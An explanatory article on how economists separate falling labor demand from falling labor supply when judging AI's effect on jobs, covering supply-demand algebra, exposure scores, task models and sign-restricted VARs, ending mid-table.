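# Is AI cutting demand for workers? Telling labor demand shocks from supply shifts in early wage and employment data

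## How wages and employment move when demand or supply shifts

Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, can do part of the work of programmers, customer service agents and many other office workers. To find out whether it also reduces the number of people employers want to hire, economists look mainly at how many people work in a given kind of job and what the job pays. Labor demand is the number of workers employers want at a given wage, and labor supply is the number of people who offer to do the work at that wage. Statistical agencies don't observe either one directly. They observe employment and pay, which depend on both, so a fall in employment can come from lower demand or lower supply.

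Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large US payroll processor. They found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. A fall in either labor demand or labor supply could produce this gap. The natural reading is that employers stopped hiring juniors whose work a model can now do, but recent graduates might instead have decided that these fields had no future and applied elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as an early indicator, not an estimate of what AI caused.

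Data on moves into and out of work only partly distinguish a fall in labor demand from a fall in supply. Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations mainly because fewer people moved straight from outside the workforce into a job, with layoffs playing little part. But a graduate who applies and gets no offer can look much like one who never applied. Work by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported by the trade publication CIO Dive, points more clearly to weaker demand. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points, and most of the fall appeared as higher unemployment, so these people still wanted jobs. However, that result covers young people in all occupations, and it is hard to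 narrow to exposed jobs because many first-time job seekers have no previous occupation for a survey to record. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) note this in a report for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and add that young people who do not enter exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to school.

### The two curves

Dvorkin and Marks (2026), in *Drivers of Wage and Employment Growth in Recent Years*, write the standard model of a labor market as two straight lines in logarithms, a scale on which small changes read as percentages:

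Demand: ln E = α − β ln w

Supply: ln E = γ + δ ln w

E is employment and w is the wage. When the wage rises one percent, employers want β percent less labor and people offer δ percent more. β is the elasticity of labor demand, and δ is the elasticity of labor supply. α represents everything else that affects how many workers employers want, and γ represents everything else that affects how many people offer to work. A labor demand shock is a change in α, and a labor supply shock is a change in γ.

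The wage settles where the two quantities are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal, solving for ln w, and taking changes (written Δ) gives

Δln w = (Δα − Δγ) / (β + δ)

Δln E = (δΔα + βΔγ) / (β + δ)

The wage depends on the difference between the demand and supply shifts. Employment depends on a weighted average of the two, in which the demand shift is weighted by the elasticity of supply (δ) and the supply shift by the elasticity of demand. When workers have nowhere else to go (δ near zero), a fall in demand mostly cuts their pay and leaves them employed. When they can leave easily, even a small pay cut sends them elsewhere, so the fall in demand mostly reduces employment.

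If only one curve moves, there are four possible cases.

| Labor demand or supply | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises | up | up |
| Demand falls | down | down |
| Supply rises | down | up |
| Supply falls | up | down |

Employment falls in two of the table's four rows, and the direction of the wage change distinguishes them. A Dallas Fed analysis applies this reasoning to AI. If the technology were simply automating jobs, both pay and employment in exposed occupations should fall. The analysis found that employment had fallen but found no relationship between an occupation's exposure and its wage growth after 2022, a combination that is not in the table.

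For example, let β = 1 and δ = 0.5. If employers want 10% fewer workers at every wage, the wage falls by 10/1.5, or 6.7%. Employment falls by half as much, 3.3%, because the lower wage leads employers to keep some workers they would otherwise have dropped. If instead 10% fewer people offer to work at every wage, the wage rises 6.7% and employment falls 6.7%. If both shifts happen together, their effects on the wage cancel and employment falls 10%.

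Steady pay with falling employment therefore fits a fall in both demand and supply, but it also fits at least two cases in which only demand falls. In the first, supply is very elastic. With δ = 10 and β still at 1, an 11% fall in demand lowers employment 10% and the wage only 1%, which noise in the wage data could easily hide. In the second, the wage has not had time to move. The formulas assume that pay adjusts until the market clears. If employers are slow to change pay, a 10% fall in demand lowers employment 10% and leaves the wage flat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment among young workers has come through headcount rather than base pay, and the two curves alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

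### From the data back to the shifts

Researchers have Δln E and Δln w and want Δα and Δγ. Rearranging the two curves gives

Δα = Δln E + βΔln w

Δγ = Δln E − δΔln w

If we knew the elasticities of labor demand (β) and labor supply (δ), we could calculate both shifts from the changes in employment and the wage. Suppose employment in an occupation has fallen 6% and the wage 2%. Demand has then fallen by 8% if β = 1 and by about 6.8% if β = 0.42. The estimate for supply varies much more across plausible elasticities. Supply has fallen by 5% if δ = 0.5, has not changed if δ = 3, and has risen by 4% if δ = 5.

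The directions in the table are therefore enough to identify one shift, but not to rule out the other. When pay and employment fall together, Δα is negative for any positive β, so demand must have fallen, and supply may have fallen too. When employment falls and pay rises, supply must have fallen, but demand may have fallen as well. If employment is down 6% and pay is up 4%, demand has fallen by 2% when β = 1, and has risen only if the elasticity is above 1.5. Dvorkin and Marks acknowledge that when both shocks arrive at once the changes "cannot be pinned down exactly". They work with "net" shocks, sorted by direction, instead of the underlying ones.

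Published estimates of the elasticity of labor demand are plentiful but vary widely. In *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014) collected 1,334 of them from 151 studies. In the notation used here, the mean is 0.55, the median is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.75. Some of the spread is real, because employers respond less in the short run than in the long run, and more when the workers are low-skilled. Some of it comes from the research process, since Lichter and colleagues find signs that journals and researchers favor large effects. They conclude that there is "no central elasticity of labor demand" to plug into a model.

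Estimating β is also circular, because it requires wage changes unrelated to demand, and β was supposed to help separate those from changes caused by demand. Most of the studies assume that the individual firm takes the wage as given, and fewer than a fifth of the estimates use an outside source of variation in pay.

The supply side is harder still, because δ differs across occupations. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, inferred it from how often people in German career records switched between each pair of occupations. Where few people enter or leave in ordinary times, higher pay attracts few newcomers. Supply was less elastic in occupations with more licensing and other entry restrictions. They also found that demand shocks between 1985 and 2010 tended to hit related occupations together.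 This left workers in declining occupations with fewer growing ones to move to, so more of the adjustment fell on wages. If AI affects many kinds of office work at once, workers will face the same problem, and an elasticity estimated in calmer times will overstate how easily they can move.

Böhm and colleagues estimate that demand shocks account for about 60% of the variation in employment growth across German occupations over those 25 years, supply shifts for about 20%, and differences in elasticities for the rest. When an occupation shrinks, falling demand is a good first guess, but the share due to supply is too large to ignore.

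### Two questions that people often merge

Even if a study showed that demand for junior programmers had fallen, AI would not necessarily be the cause. Recessions also cut labor demand, as do higher interest rates, which make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Whether demand or supply shifted is a separate question from whether AI caused the shift.

AI can also shift labor supply, so a supply shock may itself be an effect of AI. Seamans (2026), in *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, points to freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who have repositioned themselves as demand changed. How this enters the model depends on why people move. Someone who leaves translation because the pay has dropped is moving along the supply curve, which δ already accounts for. A student who avoids translation because of what it might pay in ten years shifts the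 curve, lowering γ today. When displaced translators move into copy editing, supply there rises, pay falls and employment grows. A researcher who looked only at copy editing would correctly record a labor supply shock but could easily miss that AI had caused it. Many other supply shocks are unrelated to AI, such as the early retirements during the pandemic and the changes in immigration policy that Dvorkin and Marks mention.

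Looking at wages and employment together helps economists tell whether demand or supply has shifted. To tell whether AI or something else caused the shift, they also need to identify which jobs are exposed to AI, so that they can compare those jobs with the rest.

### AI exposure scores

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI can do, or how much of that work people are using AI to do. The most common one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged every task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes at equal quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

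Such ratings describe what was feasible in early 2023, and they depend on the rater. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the exercise with three newer models, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The newer models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work.

Other scores use records of what people ask AI systems to do. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task only if it is feasible under the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. They give full weight to uses that automate the task and half weight to those that assist a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are feasible for a language model under the ratings, while the usage measure covers 33%. One task with the top rating, authorizing drug refills, never appeared in Claude's traffic.

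Usage records also describe only one company's customers, which is a serious problem for any study that relies on a single usage score. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US jobs. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment comparison ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer customers to its business customers reversed the sign. When they reweighted the data to match the actual workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and the one based on Microsoft's Copilot by 42%.

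A high score of either kind means that AI affects much of the work. Neither kind shows whether employers will want fewer people for that work, or more because each has become more productive.

### Three dates

Comparisons of exposed and less exposed jobs usually start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models came into wide use. Two other events overlap with that date. One is the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. By Dvorkin and Marks's count, US employers added an average of 377,000 jobs a month in 2022, against 122,000 in 2024, and hourly pay was growing by as much as 6% a year in early 2022. Firms that hired far more people than they needed during the boom would have cut back later with or without AI. The other is the rise in interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to over 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, and ChatGPT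 appeared about halfway through the increases.

The timing of a decline gives some evidence of its cause. A review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. They think interest rates fit this timing better than language models do. That would still be a labor demand shock, but AI would not have started it.

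## What theory predicts when AI takes over tasks

In the supply and demand model, a fall in labor demand lowers both pay and employment, so that is the first pattern to look for if AI reduces the number of workers employers want. But AI could produce other patterns. It can make a product so cheap that customers buy much more of it. It can also change who is able to do a job or which workers stay in it, so average pay can change even if nobody's salary does. Pay may also respond late, and more in some occupations than in others. Some of the resulting combinations of pay and employment changes look exactly like the effects of a labor supply shock.

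### Replacing workers and selling more

Suppose AI lets each translator get through twice as much text, and competition halves the price of a translation. Whether the occupation shrinks depends on how much more translation customers buy. Let ψ be the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls one percent. If ψ is 0.5, halving the price raises purchases by 41%, and the work needs 29% fewer translators. If ψ is 1.34, purchases rise to about two and a half times their earlier level, and the work needs 27% more translators.

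AI also does some tasks outright, so that a translation contains less human work. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, put both forces into one model. They write σ for how readily employers substitute machines for workers as machines get cheaper, and κ for how readily workers move between occupations. κ plays the part that δ, the elasticity of labor supply, played in the two-curve model. When machines improve in one occupation and its output becomes cheaper to produce, the wage there for a given amount of skill changes, relative to other occupations, by

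Δln(relative wage) = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × Δln(relative cost)

Because the cost change is negative, relative pay falls if σ is larger than ψ, as employers replace workers faster than sales grow. If ψ is larger, relative pay rises. If the two are equal, relative pay and employment do not change, however much the machines have improved.

With Carpena and Galle's illustrative values of σ = 1.95, ψ = 1.34 and κ = 2.9, a 10% fall in cost lowers relative pay by about 1.6%. An occupation's share of workers changes by κ times the change in its wage, so employment falls by about 4.6%. A technology that clearly replaces workers can therefore lower pay by too little to detect in noisy survey data.

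When the model is applied to language models, real wages rise in every occupation, with scientific technicians and administrative workers gaining the least. A comparison of more and less exposed jobs would measure only the difference in their wage gains. The model's calibration also draws on early findings of displacement, including those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so the model is not separate evidence that displacement is happening.

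An occupation's average exposure score does not determine whether demand will rise or fall either. Two jobs can both score 0.5, one because AI can speed up half the tasks and do nothing for the rest, the other because it can help somewhat with every task. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, argue that demand should hold up better in the first job, because people can move their time to the tasks AI doesn't affect. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything telephone operators did, and demand for them collapsed, whereas a tool that files expense reports for academic economists gives them more time for research.

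Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on US census occupations over more than a century. They matched the text of patents to descriptions of each occupation's tasks, which a language model wrote for every decade from 1850 to 2010. Employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new technology. At the same average exposure, it grew faster where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Employment fell among people already in the exposed jobs, and in estimates that did not account for concentration, the effect was stronger for older workers. The decline in the ADP payroll data is among the youngest workers, so if AI caused it, its effect does not follow the earlier age pattern.

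Automation must lower costs substantially to increase demand for a product. If software does a task only slightly more cheaply than the person it replaces, prices barely change and customers have little reason to buy more. Economists call this "so-so" automation, and lecture slides from MIT (2026) list it as the exception to the rule that automation may raise wages.

### Automating the easy tasks or the hard ones

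Schmidt and colleagues interpret their employment results as shifts in labor demand. But their method isolates the effect of technology, which can also shift labor supply by changing how many people are able to do a job.

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) attributes the difference to the kinds of task that computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic and left clerks to work out why figures didn't match. Inventory systems did the pricing and record-keeping, the harder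 part of the job, and left clerks the counting and stocking.

In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker has a level of expertise and can do any task up to that level. A job is a bundle of tasks, and whoever holds it must be able to do all the tasks that machines cannot, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. When machines take over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, produce more and earn more, but less expert people still cannot enter. Employment in the job falls relative to occupations that have opened up to them. When machines take over the hardest task too, anyone can do what is left, so people arrive from elsewhere and the wage drops to that of work that needs no training.

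Pay in an occupation can rise for a while as automation moves from its less expert tasks to its more expert ones, then drop abruptly when the last expert task is automated. Rising pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that its pay will hold.

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, reasoning that a specialized word such as "conduit" appears only where plain words would take too long. Pay rose by about 18% where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, and employment fell by about 5% where it rose by a tenth of a standard deviation. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with 3.3% higher pay and 14% more employment. They conclude that a change in the number of tasks acts like a demand shift, while a change in the expertise they require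 acts like a supply shift.

The vocabulary measure has obvious faults. For example, executives score low because their duties are described in vague phrases such as "prepare plans". A more serious problem is that Autor and Thompson assume customers respond strongly to lower prices, with an elasticity above one in every occupation. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that fewer of them could do all the accounting that firms wanted. In that case, the fall in employment was a demand shock, and the rise in pay needs another explanation, such as the departure of the least skilled clerks.

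If the model is right, AI can move wages and employment in opposite directions, which is the usual sign of a labor supply shift. When AI automates the expert part of a job, more people can offer to do the work at a given wage, so γ rises, pay falls and employment grows. This is a labor supply shock caused by AI. When AI automates the easy part, fewer people qualify for the job, so γ falls, pay rises and employment shrinks. An economist who looked only at these directions would conclude that workers had left the field by choice, and might count the result as evidence that AI was not the cause, even though the people who no longer qualify may still want the job.

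In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) find a similar supply effect from what they call simplification, where a person still does the task but AI lowers the skill it requires. They introduced it because less skilled workers gained more from AI than skilled ones in several experiments. In their simulations, based on career data from a long-running US survey, the occupations that gain the most employment are often those whose relative pay falls the most. Ordinary automation, and AI that speeds up every worker in a task equally, barely change relative pay in these simulations. The projections rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do to each task, and nobody has yet observed the pattern for AI at that scale.

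Whether a task counts as expert depends on who does it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) treats basic coding as inexpert for a senior software engineer but expert for a junior developer. If junior development is its own occupation, automating basic coding should open it to more people and lower its pay. The ADP records don't fit that prediction, because they show fewer young workers in exposed occupations. They fit better if juniors and seniors belong to one occupation that has lost its easy tasks, since the remaining work then demands more than a beginner can offer. But the drop in young workers would also fit if there were simply less work to do, so employment data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

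Autor and Thompson's expertise model and the model of Schmidt and colleagues also make different predictions for a common case, in which AI takes over a few easy tasks and leaves the rest of a job alone. Schmidt and colleagues treat this as concentrated exposure, which should support labor demand and help both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson also expect pay to rise, but they expect employment to fall, so only employment data can distinguish the two models in this case.

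### Average pay when the mix of workers changes

Suppose a firm employs 50 juniors at $60,000 and 50 seniors at $120,000, so average pay is $90,000. The firm adopts AI and cuts 20 juniors. The remaining 30 juniors and 50 seniors average $97,500, 8.3% more, though nobody got a raise.

In the averages, employment falls 20% and pay rises, which looks like a fall in supply. With β = 1, the formula for the demand shift gives a fall in demand of about 12%, although the firm wanted 20% fewer people at unchanged salaries. The averages can even hide pay cuts. If the firm also cut every remaining salary by 5%, average pay would be $92,625, still higher than before. It would drop below its original level only if the cut exceeded 7.7%.

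AI can also lower an occupation's average wage without changing what existing staff earn, if it lets less expert people in. Autor and Thompson tried to measure how much of their wage result came from changes in who worked in an occupation and how much from changes in what the same people earned. They found signs of both but could not separate them with any precision.

In Carpena and Galle's model, changes in who works in an occupation hide the pay loss. When the wage for a given amount of skill falls in an exposed occupation, the less suited workers leave, which raises the average skill of those who remain. Under the distribution of talent the model assumes, this rise offsets the lower wage. Within a demographic group, average earnings therefore remain the same in every occupation of the same broad family, whatever has happened to any one person's pay. Carpena and Galle chose that distribution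 because it makes the mathematics manageable, and real talent may not follow it. Still, the model could also explain why the Dallas Fed found falling employment but no visible effect on pay.

Average starting pay can also change because the mix of jobs changes. Hazell and Taska (2023) give the example of an economy with well-paid bankers and badly paid baristas. If baristas become a larger share of new hires, the average starting wage falls even though neither job pays less. Earlier studies had used the average wage of all new hires, but *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* used wages posted in job advertisements to compare pay for the same job over time.

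Following the same worker in the same job solves the problem for existing staff, but it leaves out people who lost their jobs and people who were never hired. Measured pay can therefore stay steady while employers stop hiring newcomers to the occupation.

### Pay that moves slowly

Hazell and Taska's main finding is that starting pay rarely falls. The posted wage for a given job changes infrequently. It rises readily when unemployment falls but hardly responds when unemployment rises. Starting pay matters particularly for hiring, because employers consider what a new worker will cost when deciding whether to open a position.

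Employers also seldom cut the salaries of existing staff, but they can freeze pay while prices rise. In the example with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, a 10% fall in demand should eventually lower the wage by 6.7%. With inflation at 3% a year, a pay freeze would take a little over two years to lower the real wage that far.

Before pay adjusts, the drop in employment is three times as large as it will be afterwards. Early data therefore overstate the lasting job losses from a given drop in demand and understate the lasting fall in pay. If AI keeps improving and demand keeps falling, pay may never fully adjust.

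Hiring usually falls before layoffs begin. Suppose 20 people leave a department of 100 each year and the employer hires 20 to replace them. If the employer wants only 90 workers, it can hire 10 instead. Employment then falls by 10% and hiring by half, without any dismissals or pay cuts. Nearly all of the loss falls on people looking for their first job.

Because wages rise more easily than they fall, an early comparison of pay across occupations may also show gains from AI more clearly than losses. Pay can rise quickly in jobs that gain from AI while staying the same in jobs that lose from it.

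### Employers' power over pay

The two-curve model assumes that employers compete for workers and must pay the going wage. In practice changing jobs takes time and effort, and an employer that pays a little less than its rivals does not lose everyone at once. Economists call the resulting ability to hold down wages monopsony power. In the standard model an employer sets

wage = ε / (1 + ε) × value of the worker's output

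where ε is the percentage by which the firm's own workforce would shrink if it alone cut pay by one percent. It differs from δ, which describes the supply of labor to the whole occupation. With ε = 4, workers receive 80% of the value of what they produce. If AI reduces the number of offers from other firms and ε falls to 2, they receive 67%, a pay cut of about a sixth for people whose own output is worth exactly what it was.

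The effect on employment is ambiguous. Fewer people quit, so more stay in their jobs at lower pay. But an employer with more power also has a reason to hire less, since attracting extra people would mean raising pay for everyone. Hiring probably falls because there are fewer departures to replace. The data would then show lower pay with few job losses, which an economist could mistake for an increase in labor supply.

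Carpena and Galle, like Althoff and Reichardt, assume perfect competition among employers, so their results leave this effect out. If it is large, the models understate how much pay falls in occupations where workers are getting fewer outside offers.

### Where displaced workers can go

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) finds that demand shocks in the United States hit similar occupations together, so displaced workers often have no unaffected job they can easily move into. Böhm and colleagues found the same for Germany. A data analyst, for example, could move most easily into financial analysis or market research, but AI can do much of the same work there. Management is less exposed to AI but draws less on what the analyst knows.

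Fan mapped 306 occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. Workers move more easily between occupations that are closer together on this map. Fan estimated how easily they move, expressed as an elasticity, from how employment and wages responded to automation between 1980 and 2010. If every move is equally easy, as conventional models assume, the elasticity is 3.12. If ease depends on distance, it is 4.8 among cognitive occupations and only 1.10 across different kinds of skill.

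The elasticity that applies depends on how widely the shock spreads. If AI hit only data analysts, they could move to other cognitive jobs, and the high elasticity of 4.8 would limit the fall in their pay. If it hits most cognitive jobs at once, switching between them helps little, and the elasticity is closer to 1.10. In the two-curve model with β = 1, pay falls by 1/(1 + δ) of the fall in demand. That share is 24% if δ is 3.12 and 48% if δ is 1.10.

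Fan's full model gives a similar range, with 20% to 50% of a demand shock passing into wages, compared with a uniform 30% in the conventional model. The share was 40–45% for production workers, who faced automation in neighboring jobs as well as their own. By changing occupation, workers recovered only about 20% of the pay they lost to automation, less than the 30% the conventional model predicts. Cognitive skills transfer better than manual ones, so office workers may do better than factory workers did, but only if some nearby jobs are safe from automation.

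The effects also depend on how fast automation spreads. It spread gradually after 1985, and workers changing occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand. Fan simulated AI reaching the same scale by 2030. In that case, occupational moves absorb less than a third of the shock at first, and pay falls sharply. The simulation assumes wages adjust freely. If they were sticky, the early losses would appear more in employment and less in pay.

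Carpena and Galle are more optimistic about mobility than Fan. They estimate that workers move fairly easily between occupations of the same type (routine or non-routine), less easily between types, and less easily as they age. Applied to language models, their model predicts considerable shifts in employment between occupations and smaller differences in pay. One likely reason for the disagreement is that their two broad groups each contain exposed and unexposed jobs, so displaced workers can move to unexposed jobs of the same type, while in Fan's finer map the nearest jobs tend to be exposed too. Data on pay and job-switching can help show which is right. In either case, young workers move more easily, so the same fall in demand for an occupation should affect their employment in it more, and their pay less, than it does for older workers.

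Workers moving between occupations also complicate comparisons with unaffected jobs. In one of Carpena and Galle's simulations, machines become 10% more productive in a single occupation where they mainly replace workers. Some of those workers move to a similar occupation, and pay there falls relative to the rest of the economy even though its technology has not changed. If researchers use that second occupation as their unexposed comparison group, the measured pay gap will be too small.

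The table gives the expected changes in an exposed occupation relative to less exposed ones. "Same worker" means someone who stays in the same job throughout.

| Mechanism | Average pay | Pay of the same worker | Employment | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces tasks and sales grow little | down | down | down | down |
| AI makes output cheaper and sales grow a lot | up | up | up | up |
| AI automates the easy tasks | up | up | down | down, especially for beginners |
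| AI automates or simplifies the expert tasks | down | down | up | up |
| Employers cut mostly junior staff | up | no change | down | down |
| Pay adjusts slowly after a fall in demand | little change at first | little change at first | down, more than in the long run | down first and most |
| Fewer outside offers give employers more power | down | down | unclear | probably down |
| AI hits the jobs workers would move to (compared with a fall in demand in one occupation alone) | down more | down more | down less | down |

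## Sign restrictions: reading demand and supply from the direction of change

Economists used the directions of wage and employment changes to detect shifts in labor demand long before generative AI. In the United States, college graduates' share of all hours worked doubled between 1963 and 1987, from 13.0% to 26.3%, yet their pay rose faster than other workers' pay. If employers had kept wanting the same mix of workers, the extra graduates should have pushed down graduates' relative pay. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, turned this reasoning into a test. The test is a precursor to the sign restriction, a rule that sorts shocks by the direction in which wages and employment move.

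### A test for stable demand

Katz and Murphy treat groups of workers who differ in sex, education and experience as separate inputs to production. W is the list of the groups' wages and X is the list of the hours they work. Both are relative to the whole economy, so a general boom or a general rise in pay drops out. How much of each group employers want depends on wages and on everything else, such as technology and what customers buy. If everything else is the same in two years, t and s, then

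(W_t − W_s) · (X_t − X_s) ≤ 0

The left side is the sum, across groups, of each group's change in pay times its change in hours. If demand has not changed, this sum can't be positive, because employers use less of the groups that have become more expensive and more of those that have become cheaper. The argument assumes that production has diminishing returns and that employers choose how many people to hire at the going wage.

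Suppose juniors and seniors are groups of equal size. Juniors' relative pay falls 3% and their hours fall 10%, while seniors' pay rises 3% and their hours rise 10%. Multiplying each group's pay change by its hours change and adding the results gives (−3 × −10) + (3 × 10) = 60. The sum is positive, so demand must have shifted toward seniors. If juniors' pay had instead risen 3% and seniors' pay had fallen 3%, with the same changes in hours, the sum would be −60, and a drop in the supply of juniors alone could explain the data.

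A positive sum rules out every explanation that relies on supply alone. Such explanations remain possible if the sum is negative, but demand may have moved too. The test can also miss a fall in demand when pay does not change. If juniors' hours fall 10% and relative pay stays the same, every product is zero and the inequality holds, yet the formula Δα = Δln E + βΔln w gives a 10% fall in demand for any finite β. The inequality holds because the test sets no value for β. If employers could swap juniors for seniors almost freely, a fall in the supply of juniors would lower their employment and barely move their pay. This matters for AI because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly this combination of lower employment and steady pay in the ADP payroll records, so Katz and Murphy's test would have little chance of detecting a fall in demand there.

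Katz and Murphy applied the test to 64 groups, using surveys that cover about 1.4 million workers, and compared five-year averages centered on 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 and 1985. Five of the six comparisons among the first four periods gave negative sums and the sixth was barely positive, so changes in supply could account for most of what happened. All four comparisons with the period around 1985 gave positive sums, so supply alone could not explain the 1980s.

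They then allowed demand for each group to follow its own steady trend. Eight of the ten comparisons now gave negative sums, up from five. Steady growth in demand for educated workers and women, combined with uneven growth in their numbers, explains most of the pattern. But the inequality test cannot show what drove the growth in demand. Katz and Murphy attribute much of it to technology because most of the shift toward skilled workers happened inside narrowly defined sectors, and only part of it came from the growth of sectors that already employed many of them.

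### Sorting monthly surprises

Katz and Murphy had 25 years of data, but studying a change as recent as last spring's requires a method that works month by month. Dvorkin and Marks adapt one that the economist Adam Shapiro developed to separate supply-driven from demand-driven inflation.

Dvorkin and Marks start with a statistical model called a vector autoregression (VAR). For each of ten broad industries, such as construction or financial activities, they use it to predict a month's growth in employment and hourly pay from the growth of both over the previous 12 months. The data come from the monthly payroll survey of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover production and nonsupervisory employees, who hold about 80% of private jobs outside farming. The sample runs from February 1990 to November 2024, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic swings were so large.

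Next they subtract predicted employment and wages from actual employment and wages, which leaves a surprise in employment, u_E, and a surprise in the wage, u_w. The two-curve formulas for Δln w and Δln E also hold for these surprises, with the unexpected labor demand shift, a, replacing Δα and the unexpected labor supply shift, g, replacing Δγ.

Dvorkin and Marks then classify each industry in each month by the signs of the two surprises. If employment and pay are both above the prediction, they count it as a positive demand shock, and if both are below, as a negative one. If employment is above the prediction and pay is below, they count it as a positive supply shock, and if employment is below and pay is above, as a negative one.

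Finally, they add up the effects over time. A hiring surge in March usually affects hiring in April and May as well, and the VAR's coefficients show by how much. Growth in any month is the sum of five parts: the industry's long-run average, the current demand shock, the current supply shock, the remaining effects of past demand shocks, and the remaining effects of past supply shocks. One of the two current shocks is always zero, because the month's whole surprise is assigned to either demand or supply.

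This all-or-nothing rule is why Dvorkin and Marks write of "net" shocks. When both curves move in the same month, the sign of the wage surprise shows only which of a and g is larger. Suppose β is 0.5, close to the average estimate that Lichter and colleagues collected, and δ is 3, close to Fan's estimate for American workers. If demand unexpectedly falls 3% and supply falls 4%, the wage rises 0.3% and employment falls 3.1%. The rule therefore counts the month as a negative supply shock and attributes all 3.1 points to supply. But the fall in demand caused 2.6 of those points, even though it was the smaller shift.

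A gradual fall in demand raises another problem. Once employment in an industry has been shrinking for several months, the VAR predicts part of the next month's decline, so the later months contain smaller surprises. The VAR then attributes most of the later decline to earlier shocks, and if those shocks were mislabeled, much of the later decline is mislabeled too.

### What elasticities add

If we know both elasticities, we can calculate the two shifts from the surprises in the example: the demand shift is Δα = −3.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about −3%, and the supply shift is Δγ = −3.1 − 3 × 0.3, or about −4%. If the supply elasticity δ were 0.5 instead of 3, the same surprises would imply a supply shift of about −3.3%, and demand would account for 48% of the fall in employment instead of 82%.

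A VAR provides some information about the elasticities, but not enough to determine them. Assume that demand news and supply news are unrelated to each other. Let V_E and V_w be the variances of the employment and wage surprises, and C their covariance. Then the two-curve formulas imply

δ = (V_E + βC) / (C + βV_w)

This is one equation with two unknowns. For example, if V_E = V_w = 1 and C = 0.3, then β = 0.5 requires δ = 1.44, β = 1 requires δ = 1, and β = 2 requires δ = 0.70. These pairs all fit the data equally well, and more months of data would not favor one over another. Economists call this set identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value.

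In this example, δ must lie between 0.3 and 3.3, while β can be any positive number. Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) showed in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* that whenever the surprises in price and quantity are positively correlated, even unlimited data adds nothing to what the researcher assumed about the elasticity of demand. They recommend stating that assumption openly, as a probability distribution based on earlier research, and then combining it with the data. If earlier studies made a β between 0.25 and 1 most plausible, δ in the example would most likely lie between 1 and 2.

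Researchers who use signs alone also make assumptions, though less visible ones. The most common procedure generates random candidate models that all fit the data and keeps those with the right signs. How often each kind of candidate appears depends on how the procedure draws them, and Lanne, Luoto and Rybarczyk (2026) point out in *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs* that the data do not correct this choice within the range of models that have the right signs. They describe several ways to narrow that range, such as capping an elasticity or requiring a shock to affect one variable more than another. In studies of the oil market, economists capped the short-run elasticity of supply because the signs alone allowed implausibly large values.

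Earlier research has not settled on a β for AI, and a δ from calmer times may be too high. The assumption that the two kinds of news are unrelated is also weak. If a new model leads employers to post fewer junior programming jobs and students to choose other fields, demand and supply fall together for the same reason. A method that assumes unrelated shocks would then get both the elasticities and the split wrong.

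### What the method finds for 2022 to 2025

In goods-producing industries, which include manufacturing and construction, positive demand shocks made up half of all observations in 2022 and a third in 2025. Dvorkin and Marks link the decline to higher interest rates and to consumers spending less on goods after the pandemic. In services, negative supply shocks became more common. The table shows the share of industry-months in services with each type of shock. The 2025 data run through August.

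| Type of shock in services | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
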